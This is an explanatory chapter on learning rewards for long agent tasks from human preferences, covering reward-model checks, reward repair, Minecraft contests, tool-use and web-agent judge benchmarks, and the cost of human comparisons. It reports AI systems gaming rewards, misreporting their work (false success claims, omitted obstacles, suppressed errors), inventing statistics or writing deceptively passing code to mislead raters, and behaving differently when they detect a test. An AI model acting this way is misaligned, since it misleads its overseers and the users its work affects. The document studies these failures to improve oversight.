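To check whether the agent is improving, raters can compare its latest runs with runs from an earlier policy. If the reward model's scores have risen but raters prefer the earlier runs, training should stop until someone finds out why. Fifty comparisons give a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but not a slight decline.

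This check can miss a failure that becomes more common as the success rate rises. In the drawer experiment, if raters cared only about whether the correct drawer opened, they would prefer the trained policy's run in 64% of the pairs with exactly one success, although the robot now opens the wrong drawer much more often. Raters should therefore record what went wrong in each run as well as which run was better.

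An expert should also watch the runs with the highest scores, and would immediately notice the spinning arm or the agent that never leaves its first tomato. Grouping the runs by outcome and comparing average scores helps too, because a failure can become common without ever appearing among the highest-scoring runs.

Luo and colleagues turned this into a test that developers can do before training. Developers run the initial policy, label the outcomes and check whether a failure scores above the runs it could replace. In the drawer task, a wrong-drawer run could replace any other run. In a block-stacking task, stacking the wrong block mainly replaced stacking the right one, so the researchers compared those two scores. In all nine of their studies, the test correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase, and they made seven of the predictions before training. In one arrangement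 of the blocks, the robot stacked the wrong block in 20% of runs before training and 69% afterwards.

The test took 120 to 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for one round of training. Labelling 200 ten-minute table-clearing runs at normal playback speed would still take about 33 hours. The test also can't cover behaviour that the initial policy never produces, so developers need to repeat the review as training proceeds. Even an expert will miss harm that the recording doesn't show.

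### The model's score against people's verdict

The last check compares the reward model's scores with people's judgements throughout training. At regular intervals, raters compare new runs with a fixed set of reference runs, and the Bradley–Terry model converts the results to the same scale as the learned reward. Suppose the reward model scores the new runs 2 points higher than the reference runs, which implies that raters will prefer the new runs 88% of the time. If raters actually prefer them 60% of the time, the difference is only about 0.4 points, so most of the apparent improvement isn't real.

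*Better Call Reward* (2026) shows how early in training reward and accuracy can diverge. It studies a language model that learned legal reasoning from an automatic reward, not from trajectory preferences. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of the run, the model used more citations and legal jargon. On a larger test, it got 141 answers wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4 that it had previously got wrong.

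Developers have to replace the reference runs when they become too easy to beat. Even if people's verdict keeps improving, this shows only that the current policy is good, and the reward may still be incorrect. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) avoids a popular set of robot tasks because agents can get high returns on them even with incorrect rewards. Developers can test the reward itself by freezing it and training a new agent, as Ibarz and colleagues did.

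### When to collect more comparisons

Ibarz and colleagues collected 500 comparisons before the main training began, then collected more at a rate that decreased on a fixed schedule, as in the 2017 system. The rate was half its initial value after 5 million steps and a tenth after 45 million. Their human annotators labelled a batch about every six hours, during which the agent took roughly 1.2 million steps.

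Collecting comparisons at a falling rate makes sense if the agent's behaviour changes less and less. But an agent can discover a new loophole late in training, so a developer should also collect comparisons whenever one of the checks gives a warning. Each new pair should contain the suspicious behaviour and a reasonable alternative from a similar starting point. If the robot has begun putting dishes on the floor, comparing two runs in which it does so won't teach the reward model that the counter is better.

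New comparisons don't always fix the problem. Tien and colleagues repeatedly took ten trajectories from the latest policy, added simulated preferences between them, and updated both the reward model and the policy. The policy still performed poorly after 50 rounds. They describe this as a preliminary test, and it isn't clear why the result differs from the Atari one.

They also tried penalising the agent for moving away from the behaviour in the comparisons. This made performance worse, because the agent learned to exploit the penalty as well. In the drawer experiments, limiting how far the policy moved only slowed the growth of wrong-drawer failures.

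Changing the reward model's input can work better. Luo and colleagues took the simulator's state after each run, put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, and rendered new images for Robometer to score. In these images, an arm that had opened the wrong drawer appeared to have done nothing. In the stacking arrangement with the 69% failure rate, training with these images eliminated wrong-block stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. The method requires a simulator during training, though the resulting drawer policies also worked on the physical arm.

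### Repairing a hand-written reward

A developer who can write a roughly right reward can use people's comparisons to correct it instead of replacing it. Preference-Based Reward Repair, a method from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, keeps the hand-written reward and adds a learned correction, g, at each step.

1. The agent trains on the current reward.
2. Raters compare its trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations.
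3. The program fits g to all the comparisons collected so far, and the agent trains again.

Suppose the hand-written reward gives the table-clearing robot one point for each object it removes. Sweeping 20 objects onto the floor earns 20 points, while a careful run that removes 12 earns 12. Raters prefer the careful run. An ordinary fit could match this preference by raising the careful run's score, lowering the sweeping run's score, or both. The repair method adds penalties for changing the preferred run's score, and for changing either score when the hand-written reward already ranks the pair correctly. It therefore tends to lower the sweeping run's score. A correction of −10 would leave the careful run ahead by 2 points.

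This method suits rewards that give too much credit to bad behaviour, which the researchers regard as the usual mistake. The extra penalties weaken as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, so the method can also correct other errors. The researchers tested it on four simulated tasks.

| Task | Steps per trajectory | Flaw in the hand-written reward | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes | 100 | Gives credit when tomatoes only look watered | 361 |
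| Merging traffic | 300 | Rewards average speed, so cars block the on-ramp | 361 |
| Giving insulin | 5,760 | Puts the cost of treatment before health | 1,521 |
| Setting pandemic lockdowns | 192 | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | 6,241 |

After two rounds, the repaired rewards produced better policies than every alternative on three tasks and matched the best alternative on traffic. Two rounds required 722 comparisons for tomatoes or traffic, 3,042 for insulin and 12,482 for lockdowns. These numbers are large because the program compared every trajectory from the current policy with every one from the reference policy. The 6,241 lockdown comparisons involved only 158 trajectories. (For insulin, the program cut each trajectory into thirds to save memory.)

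Because the answers were simulated, the experiments don't show whether people could judge these trajectories. In the tomato task, performance fell when the researchers made the answers considerably noisier.

The reference policy can be poor, and even a randomly initialised one gave similar results. But the hand-written reward has to contain some useful information. When the method started from a random reward, it failed to reach near-optimal performance in the tomato task.

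The researchers also froze the repaired rewards and trained new policies on them. On the traffic, insulin and lockdown tasks, the new policies performed nearly as well as possible. The insulin policy got worse with much longer training, so they recommend training a new policy for no longer than the policies used during the repair were trained.

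## Comparing whole runs by language-model agents and other long tasks

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a program to compare complete runs of up to 5,760 steps. People compared complete runs in the MineRL BASALT contests of 2021 and 2022. Contestants built agents for four tasks in the video game Minecraft that are easy to describe in a few sentences but hard to turn into a score.

### Loosely defined tasks in Minecraft

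The agents saw only the screen and acted through the keyboard and mouse, 20 times a second. In the longest task, they had 12 minutes, or 14,400 steps, to build a house in the style of the surrounding village without harming the village. The organisers ran every agent in the same test worlds. Paid raters then watched pairs of videos and picked the better run or called a draw. TrueSkill, a ranking system from online gaming, converted these judgements into an estimate of each agent's skill.

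*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2022 contest. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) releases the contest's 3,049 comparisons, which took 65 raters 273 hours.

| Task | Time limit (minutes) | Rating time per comparison (minutes) | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 3 | 5.0 | 28% |
| Build a beautiful waterfall and photograph it | 5 | 4.9 | 31% |
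| Pen two farm animals beside a village house | 5 | 5.3 | 44% |
| Build a house in the village's style | 12 | 6.2 | 44% |

The time limit is four times as long for the house as for the cave, but rating took only a quarter longer. Raters also answered at least four more questions and justified their choice in writing, which probably took much of the time. But if the agents used their full 12 minutes, raters can't have watched the house videos in full at normal speed.

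The extra questions revealed differences that can't be seen in the overall verdict. For example, the winning team's agent made waterfalls almost as reliably as the human players but chose worse locations and took worse photographs. The written justifications helped the organisers find and remove 417 careless answers.

On the combined scale, where zero is roughly average, two human players scored 2.43 and 2.17, and an agent that acted at random scored −1.35. The winning team, GoUp, scored 0.73 using hand-written scripts and trained image detectors. UniTeam came second with 0.13. Its agent searched the human demonstrations for the moment most like the current one and copied what the player did next. According to *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (2023), the agent beat every other learning-based entry.

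Two teams used human preferences. KAIROS combined imitation with a Bradley–Terry reward model and scored −0.36. KABasalt started with imitation, then fitted a reward model, and scored −0.38. The organisers' baseline, which only imitated the demonstrations, scored −0.32, so using preferences had no visible benefit.

This is weak evidence against learning from preferences, because the contest allowed little human feedback. When the organisers retrained the finalists' agents, they allowed at most ten hours of it for all four tasks. At about five minutes per comparison, that allows about 117 comparisons, or 29 per task, though short clips would allow more. The Atari agents of 2017 had 5,500 comparisons per game. KABasalt also had to make incompatible software work together before it could train anything.

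In the 2021 contest, the team NotYourRL trained a reward model that predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on every task, but using it to train the agent didn't visibly improve the agent's behaviour. The team dropped it and came third with imitation alone. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that the team had no time to collect human answers, so it used a program that always preferred human clips to the agent's, the agent's clips to random play, and later clips to earlier ones. A reward model can do well on such comparisons by learning to tell a person from a clumsy bot, without learning what makes a good waterfall.

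### Pairs of runs that use tools

A run by a language-model agent is often mostly text. It contains the user's requests, the agent's messages, its calls to tools such as a search engine or a calendar, and what the tools return. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built Plan-RewardBench to test how well AI judges and reward models compare such runs. The benchmark has 1,171 pairs of runs in four families, and both runs in a pair have the same task and available tools.

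| Family | Pairs | What the better run does | Agreement between two people (κ) | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex planning | 484 | Completes every part of the request and follows its constraints | 0.71 | 74% |
| Error recovery | 361 | Works out why a tool failed and changes its approach | 0.75 | 75% |
| Irrelevant or missing tools | 275 | Answers directly, or admits that it lacks the right tool | 0.81 | 76% |
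| Safety refusal | 51 | Refuses harmful requests promptly but still answers harmless ones | 0.86 | 85% |

About 70% of the runs came from agents attempting the tasks normally. Another 8% contained an error inserted by a fixed rule, such as a dropped constraint or a wrong sum. The remaining 22% were modified runs, including near misses made by a language model, which changed only the agent's text in a high-scoring run and left the recorded tool calls and results unchanged. For example, if a user lowers a hotel budget from $200 to $150 halfway through a conversation, a near miss might still recommend a $180 hotel from the search results, in equally fluent prose. The researchers also matched pairs for length and style so that a judge couldn't succeed by choosing the longer answer.

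Three AI judges scored each run from 1 to 5, and the researchers used the median as its score. If the scores differed by two points or more, the run was reviewed again, and the researchers discarded it if it remained ambiguous. They also discarded a pair of runs if a separate AI comparison didn't confirm which was better.

Two people then judged 291 of the pairs independently. Wang and colleagues take the agreement between these two people as evidence that the labels are reliable, but two people can agree with each other while the AI panel is wrong. Where the panel is wrong, a more accurate judge would have its correct answers marked as errors.

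The researchers tested 21 models. Some were AI judges that read both runs and chose one, and others were reward models that scored each run separately. Qwen-Plus, an AI judge, had the highest average accuracy at 69.96%, just ahead of a 70-billion-parameter reward model at 69.21%. However, four of the seven test sets in this average are about planning. If each family of test sets counted equally, GPT-5 would come first with about 72% and Qwen-Plus would fall to 67%. GPT-5 was right on 85% of the refusal pairs but only 46% of the hardest planning pairs, so a developer needs to test a judge on the kind of run it will compare.

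AI judges saw every pair in both orders, because many of them favour an answer because of its position. In tests with 100 hours of video, Islam and Song found that weaker judges changed their verdict on about half the pairs when the two answers swapped places. The more consistent judges in those tests are from a newer generation than those in Plan-RewardBench. Wang and colleagues' judges all predate the strongest models of December 2026, so their scores don't show how accurate the best current judges are.

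### How length affects the judges

Judges' accuracy on Plan-RewardBench was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens and fell sharply above 32,000, where several did worse than chance. These input lengths must count both runs in a pair, since the longest single run has 29,622 tokens, including the list of tools. A judge with a 32,000-token limit could therefore read any single run, but not every pair.

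Few pairs can be that long, because the average run in each test set has only about 1,200 to 6,600 tokens. A below-chance score on so few pairs may be bad luck. If there were ten, a judge guessing at random would get four or fewer right 38% of the time.

When Wang and colleagues counted turns instead of tokens, they found no steady decline.

| Turns in the run | Accuracy of AI judges | Accuracy of reward models that score runs separately |
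|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

AI judges did better on the longest runs than on the shortest, while the reward models were close to chance on the longest. But the mix of tasks also changes with length. Pairs about irrelevant tools average only about two turns, so they make up much of the first row and hardly appear in the last. The table therefore can't separate the effect of length from that of task difficulty.

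The longest run in the benchmark has 64 turns, and agents now work for much longer. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reproduce research papers, and its attempts averaged 733 turns after the first stage of training. Islam and Song found that accuracy fell steadily as a video collection grew from 1 hour to 100. Their judges had to find evidence in other people's videos rather than judge an agent's actions, but an AI judge of a 733-turn run also has to find the few turns that matter.

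### Errors that an agent could exploit

Wang and colleagues describe several errors that recurred across judges. In planning tasks, weaker judges often ignored a change to the user's instructions and preferred the run that carried out the original plan well. An agent trained on their judgments could learn to finish what it had started, even after the user changed the request.

When no tool was needed, judges often preferred runs that called one over runs that simply answered. Wang and colleagues call this "effort bias", which an agent could exploit by adding pointless searches. When agents had to recover from errors, judges gave credit for trying again even if the agent repeated the exact call that had failed.

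In long conversations, judges sometimes excused a harmful final action because the agent had been helpful until then. For example, a user might ask for routine repairs to a hospital's computers, then ask for a script that bypasses a security check. A judge that averages its impression of the whole run may prefer the agent that supplies the script. Some judges also preferred an agent that said it lacked the tools for a harmful request over one that refused on principle. Rewarding that excuse is risky because the agent may later get the tools.

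Judges with these weaknesses can still be useful. Wang and colleagues used several to choose the best of four attempts at each task in another tool-use set. Choosing at random scored 49.3%, Qwen-Plus scored 55.1%, and always choosing the best attempt would have scored 61.5%, so Qwen-Plus achieved almost half the possible improvement. But reinforcement learning is far more likely to exploit a judge's errors than choosing among four ordinary attempts is.

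### Expert verdicts on web and computer use

Some of the best human data on agent runs are judgments of single runs. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 runs of web agents from five existing benchmarks. Six researchers who work on web agents reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning, and recorded whether each run had succeeded, taken unnecessary actions that could cause side effects, or repeated actions in a loop. A second expert also reviewed a subset of the runs, and the two reviewers agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

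None of the 12 AI judges reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each judge accepted had failed. The benchmarks' automatic rules instead rejected some runs that had succeeded.

| Evaluator | Accepted runs that had succeeded (precision) | Successful runs it accepted (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Automatic rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |

For example, one task was to name the national park nearest to Maine's largest city. An agent answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, and the rule rejected the answer because it accepted only the park's name. Such rules leave good runs unrewarded, which is the opposite of the AI judges' error of rewarding bad runs.

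These errors can also change which agent looks better. On one set of web tasks, experts gave GPT-4o a success rate of 42% and Qwen2.5-VL 33%, but Qwen2.5-VL scored slightly higher under both the rules and the AI judge for the same runs.

The AI judges often accepted what an agent wrote about its own work. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column, but it opened one in the first row and wrote that it had found the right item, and the judge agreed. Another agent had to buy a box of cereal but stopped after putting it in the cart, and the judge reported a purchase. Judges were even worse at detecting side effects. When GPT-4o mini flagged a run for side effects, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time.

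*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found the same leniency in newer judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Its 1,019 runs cover websites, phones and desktop computers, and last up to 100 steps. Three people judged each run, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreement. On a hard subset of 284 runs, the best of 27 AI judges scored below 70% and the average was 52%. The human annotators had disagreed about most of these runs, so a single person might also have struggled with them.

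The labelling took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes per run. Three readings per run would average about 16 minutes each, but the true figure is probably lower because the total also includes the senior reviews and work on runs that the researchers later discarded.

A verdict of success or failure can't rank two successful runs, so Sun and colleagues also graded successful runs for wasted steps and for how well the actions matched the user's intention. *CUARewardBench* (2025) used human labels even for tasks that came with a test script, and its annotators checked whether the agent had made harmful, unrequested changes. It also marked bad actions in successful runs and good actions in failed ones. These labels can support comparisons, but they don't show how people weigh a slow, careful run against a quick one that leaves unwanted changes behind.

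### What each source of reward can detect

Developers can reward agents for long tasks, such as spending an hour moving a shop's customer records to a new database, with automatic tests, written rubrics, AI judges or human comparisons. These methods detect different things.

| Source of reward | A difference it detects | A difference it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic test | One run moves every record and the other loses some | Both pass, but one deletes the only backup |
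| Written rubric | Both fail, but one gets much further | One causes damage that the rubric doesn't mention |
| AI judge | One ignores an error message shown plainly in the log | One only claims to have checked the records |
| Human comparison | Both pass every check, but one is much harder to maintain | One makes a mistake in a part of the log that the rater skims |

Tests are easy to rerun and don't depend on the agent's description of its work, but they only cover the conditions someone thought to check. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, cites evidence that a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench, a collection of software repairs, came from weak tests or from solutions in the training data. It also finds that a single pass-or-fail result becomes less informative as tasks get longer. For example, an agent that loses one record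 gets zero, the same score as an agent that never starts.

A rubric gives credit for partial progress. In the database task, it might give 40% for moving the records, 40% for a working website and 20% for clear instructions. An agent that moves everything and writes the instructions but breaks the website would then get 60%. (Rewards for single steps can serve a similar purpose. Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *ToolComp*, found that reward models trained on step labels chose better tool-use runs than models trained on outcomes.)

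In KLong, a language model reads a research paper and its official code, then writes a rubric in the form of a tree of requirements for reproducing the work. The agent tries to reproduce the work without seeing that code, and an AI judge grades its program against the rubric. A complete attempt can take 12 hours, so Liu and colleagues stopped attempts early and raised the time limit in stages. They used the rubric to grade the unfinished work.

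This training raised the agent's average score on PaperBench, a test of paper reproduction, from 55.9 to 62.6. Training used a different judge from PaperBench's official one, partly to avoid teaching the agent to please the evaluator, but the two judges could still share weaknesses. Chen and colleagues warn more generally that training and evaluation can rest on the same mistaken idea of progress. KLong's judge also grades the program but not the actions that produced it, so an agent could cause damage while writing the program without losing points.

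AI judges are useful for tasks that have no written test, which include most of what people ask computer agents to do. The most accurate judges are expensive to run millions of times. Sun and colleagues trained smaller judges on about 100,000 judgements labelled without new human work, and these came closest to the expensive ones at between a thirtieth and a sixtieth of the cost. AI judges tend to accept the agent's account of what it did, so the case for hiding an agent's reasoning from human raters applies to AI judges too.

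Human comparisons are most useful for qualities that nobody has managed to specify, such as whether a house suits its village or a program will be easy to change. People can also notice damage that no rubric covers. However, they can reliably judge only the part of a run they examine, and examining an hour of work takes time.

### A budget for 1,000 comparisons

The 2022 Minecraft comparisons cost $14,849, or $4.87 for each answer the organisers kept. Raters earned $3.75 per answer, which the organisers intended to work out to $15 an hour. Because each answer took about 5 minutes instead of the expected 15, raters actually earned nearly $44 an hour. Islam and Song paid a similar amount, about $4.70 per pair, for people to check answers about long videos.

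One-hour runs cost far more to compare. The estimates below assume that:

- One rater makes each comparison and spends 5 minutes answering and giving reasons.
- Raters watch videos at normal speed.
- A log has 30,000 tokens, about as many as the longest run in Plan-RewardBench. That is roughly 22,500 words, which take 90 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.
- A rater who skims a log spends 20 minutes on it. At the base rate of the KLong agent, about 76 turns an hour, this allows 16 seconds per turn.
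- Raters earn $15 an hour for simple tasks and $75 an hour for tasks that need a software engineer.

| Method | Minutes per comparison | Hours for 1,000 | Cost at $15 an hour | Cost at $75 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch one run after the other | 125 | 2,083 | $31,250 | $156,250 |
| Watch both side by side | 65 | 1,083 | $16,250 | $81,250 |
| Read both logs in full | 185 | 3,083 | $46,250 | $231,250 |
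| Skim both logs | 45 | 750 | $11,250 | $56,250 |

Christiano and colleagues estimated $36 of labour for 5,500 comparisons of short clips. A detailed log of a whole run can take longer to read than the run itself took, so reading a log saves time only if the rater skips most of it. Skimming is the fastest option, but it is also the most likely to miss something like a deleted backup.

The actual cost would be higher. The Minecraft organisers discarded 12% of answers, so at that rate a developer would have to pay for about 1,140 comparisons to keep 1,000. Raters called 37% of the remaining pairs draws, which would leave about 630 with a winner. Having three people judge each pair, as in OSReward, would triple the cost. Some research results would need a specialist rather than a software engineer, because only a specialist can see that a plausible conclusion is wrong.

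A developer can save viewing time by having each rater watch ten runs of the same task and rank them. Each ranking contains 45 pairs, so 1,000 pairs of hour-long runs would take about 222 hours to watch instead of 2,000. But the pairs aren't independent, so they provide less information than separate comparisons could. Ten runs have about 3.6 million possible orders, so a ranking gives at most 22 bits of information, about half the maximum from 45 separate comparisons. The rater also has to remember runs from many hours earlier.

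It may be better to save human comparisons for the pairs that other methods can't decide. If 43% of runs succeed, as in OSReward, then about 490 of 1,000 random pairs contain one success and one failure, which a good test can tell apart. Both runs fail in about 325 pairs, and a rubric can compare their progress. That leaves about 185 pairs of successful runs for people to compare. People should also compare a random 100 of the other pairs, because tests and rubrics make mistakes too. At 65 minutes each, these 285 comparisons would take about 309 hours, less than a third of the time needed to watch all 1,000 pairs side by side.

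## Judging tasks where the better outcome is hard to see

Once the easy pairs have been decided with tests and rubrics, people compare the pairs in which both runs pass every check. One run may still be much worse than the other. Suppose two agents each move a shop's customer records to a new database. Both websites work, both logs are readable and both final reports are clear, but one run has a fault that the rater is likely to miss.

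- **A delayed consequence.** The new database copes with today's traffic but will slow to a crawl in December, when the shop has ten times as many customers.
- **A fault that takes expertise to recognise.** The log shows that the agent stored passwords with an outdated method, which means nothing to most raters but would alarm a security engineer.
- **An omission.** The agent couldn't read 300 old records, skipped them and reported that the move was complete.

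These faults need different remedies. Even the security engineer may not foresee the December slowdown, and waiting until December won't reveal weak passwords unless someone attacks the shop. Anyone who thinks to count the records can discover that some are missing.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make faults in a language model's output harder to recognise. They used two small models that are now well out of date. One read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve difficult coding problems.

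The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. A task-specific one imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and a general one was trained on users' preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they studied how people check programs. Their evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest official tests for each problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts.

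People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it. Each task used 250 questions.

| Task and reward | Change in how often people approved | People's error rate, before → after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after |
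|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. With the task-specific reward, readers were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

On the reading task, the trained model supported wrong answers with invented statistics or selective quotations, and kept its argument consistent. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. On the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, although training had never used those tests. Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the evaluator's first test. One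 program from the trained model that passed all the evaluator's tests passed only 26.8% of the official tests, while the program the model wrote for the same problem before training passed 58.3%. The trained model's wrong programs also had more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their tests.

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't being lazy. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

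Only the people who tested the finished models had a time limit. The judgements behind the task-specific reward came from people with no time limit, so giving raters more time doesn't necessarily prevent the problem. Still, evaluators with an hour per answer might have caught more of the errors. The programming result is also less certain, with only ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049. People judged one output at a time, so the study doesn't show how they would have done with a correct answer beside the wrong one.

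### Research results and progress reports

Open-ended research is harder to judge than a reading question because there is no answer key. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) addressed this by taking research questions from two unpublished papers. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer each question and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

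The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors firmly rejected both papers because the agents had made little progress on the research questions. The recurring failures included poor judgement about what makes research worth publishing. That is hard to put in a rubric, and a rater from another field might well miss it in a paper with working code and tidy graphs. The study included no such raters, so it doesn't show how often they would miss it. It also covered only two questions, and the original authors may have favoured approaches like their own.

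Judging just two research projects well took a lot of time. The reviewers had spent months on the same questions, and the research team spent over a hundred hours going through the agents' logs. At the $75 an hour assumed earlier for a software engineer, a hundred hours would cost $7,500.

Omissions can take much less effort to catch. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the models' safety documentation, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the models otherwise performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. He doesn't find this reassuring, because he expects such tests to become more misleading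 as models improve.

OpenAI's result doesn't show that human preferences caused the omissions, but preferences could encourage them, just as they taught the agent in the CUDA example to suppress error messages. To prevent this, a program can count the records before and after the move and show the rater both numbers.

A developer can also plant obstacles, for example by removing a file before the run starts. A program can then check whether the agent's report mentions the missing file, so no rater has to notice if the report leaves it out. But an agent may detect that the obstacle is a test and be candid only in such cases. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting evaluations than its predecessor did.

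### What more labels do to a systematic error

Suppose raters compare a sound database move with one that has the password fault, and prefer the faulty one 60% of the time because its log looks tidier. This is close to the error rate of Wen and colleagues' readers once the model had been trained with the task-specific reward. For simplicity, suppose also that the reward model gives all sound runs one score and all faulty runs another.

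Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% preference corresponds to a gap of log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 in favour of the faulty runs. After n votes, the standard error of the estimated gap is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\times 0.6\times 0.4}}$$

which gives these results.

| | 100 labels | 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Expected votes for the faulty runs | 60 | 6,000 |
| Score advantage of the faulty runs (95% range) | 0.01 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 0.45 |
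| Chance that most votes favour the sound runs | 1.7% | practically zero |

With 100 labels, the reward model probably learns the wrong ranking, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. With 10,000 labels, it learns the wrong ranking and estimates the gap precisely. If raters instead preferred the *sound* runs 60% of the time, 100 labels would give those runs a majority with 97% probability, and more labels would make the right ranking more certain. More labels help only if raters are right more often than wrong on the kind of pair being compared.

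Training can turn a modest bias into a large change in behaviour. Suppose the agent initially produces sound and faulty runs equally often, and training uses the penalty formula from the drawer-opening experiments. With a weak penalty (β = 0.1), the gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of a faulty run by e^4.1, or about 58, so about 98% of the trained agent's runs have the password fault.

The usual checks on labels make matters worse when raters favor the worse trajectory more often than the better one. If they pick the better one only 40% of the time, a reward model with the wrong ranking matches 60% of their new votes and one with the correct ranking matches 40%, so a developer who picks the model that best predicts the votes picks the wrong one. Taking the majority vote of five such raters lowers the chance of a correct label from 40% to 32%, assuming they err independently.

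The developer needs some pairs whose correct answer is known from another source, such as a security audit. Raters would be expected to get about 120 out of 200 such pairs wrong. If they were guessing, they would do that badly only about 0.3% of the time, so the audit would reveal a real bias. However, the developer can find the bias this way only if someone already suspects that passwords are worth auditing.

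### Simulating the consequences or waiting for them

Asking for a preference later lets the evaluator see delayed consequences, but it makes labels slow and expensive to collect. A shop owner can say which database was better after using it through December. If an agent did the work in March, that judgment comes nine months later, when training has probably replaced the agent's policy. The shop has also lost a season's sales to produce one label.

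*RLHS* simulates the outcome instead of waiting for it. Its main test is a chatbot that advises shoppers, and its training data come from the following steps.

1. The chatbot sees a table of three products, with a price and eight features for each, some of them unspecified. A simulated customer, who can't see the table, asks about a requirement such as 8K resolution.
2. The customer buys one of the products or nothing.
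3. A language model acting as a *world model*, meaning a model that predicts what happens next, reveals whether the purchase meets the requirement.
4. An AI judge compares two such conversations, knowing how each turned out, and picks the better service.
5. Training adjusts the chatbot to fit these preferences.

The comparison group skipped step 3, so its judge gave an immediate verdict. The difference can be written in terms of U, the customer's eventual benefit, and s, the true situation after the conversation:

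$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}[U],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[U]$$

Here b is what the customer believes after talking to the chatbot, and P is what the world model predicts. The chatbot can raise the first quantity by making a false claim that changes b, but it can't raise the second this way if the world model never receives the conversation as input.

Whether the chatbot's claims can sway the evaluation matters more than whether the world model is accurate. Suppose a suitable product is worth 1 to the customer and an unsuitable one −1. A world model that is wrong 20% of the time, whatever the chatbot says, values them at 0.6 and −0.6 on average, so it still ranks them correctly. A customer who believes a false claim that the unsuitable product is suitable 90% of the time values that product at 0.8 on average.

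In the simulated shop, training on immediate feedback raised customers' satisfaction, but their actual benefit fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When it was trained on feedback based on simulated outcomes, both satisfaction and benefit rose. The researchers then had 200 people shop with chatbots trained in each way, but none of the training feedback came from people.

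| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Customers who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Customers were about equally satisfied with both chatbots before they knew the outcome, so their ratings at that point would not have revealed that one chatbot was giving much worse advice. The improvement also carried over to a general benchmark. The average score on its hallucination tests, which check whether a model makes things up, was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after training with immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with simulated outcomes.

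The main objection is that real consequences are much harder to simulate than a purchase, where the outcome depends on a table of product features. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple query to a world model may not capture complex chains of cause and effect. Long tasks also make it harder to keep the world model independent of the agent. Predictions about a television don't need to use what a chatbot says about it, but predictions of how a database will behave in December have to be based on the agent's work. An agent could then learn to write code or comments that make the forecast too optimistic. For software, it would be safer to run the database under ten times the normal traffic and measure how it behaves.

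### Splitting the task

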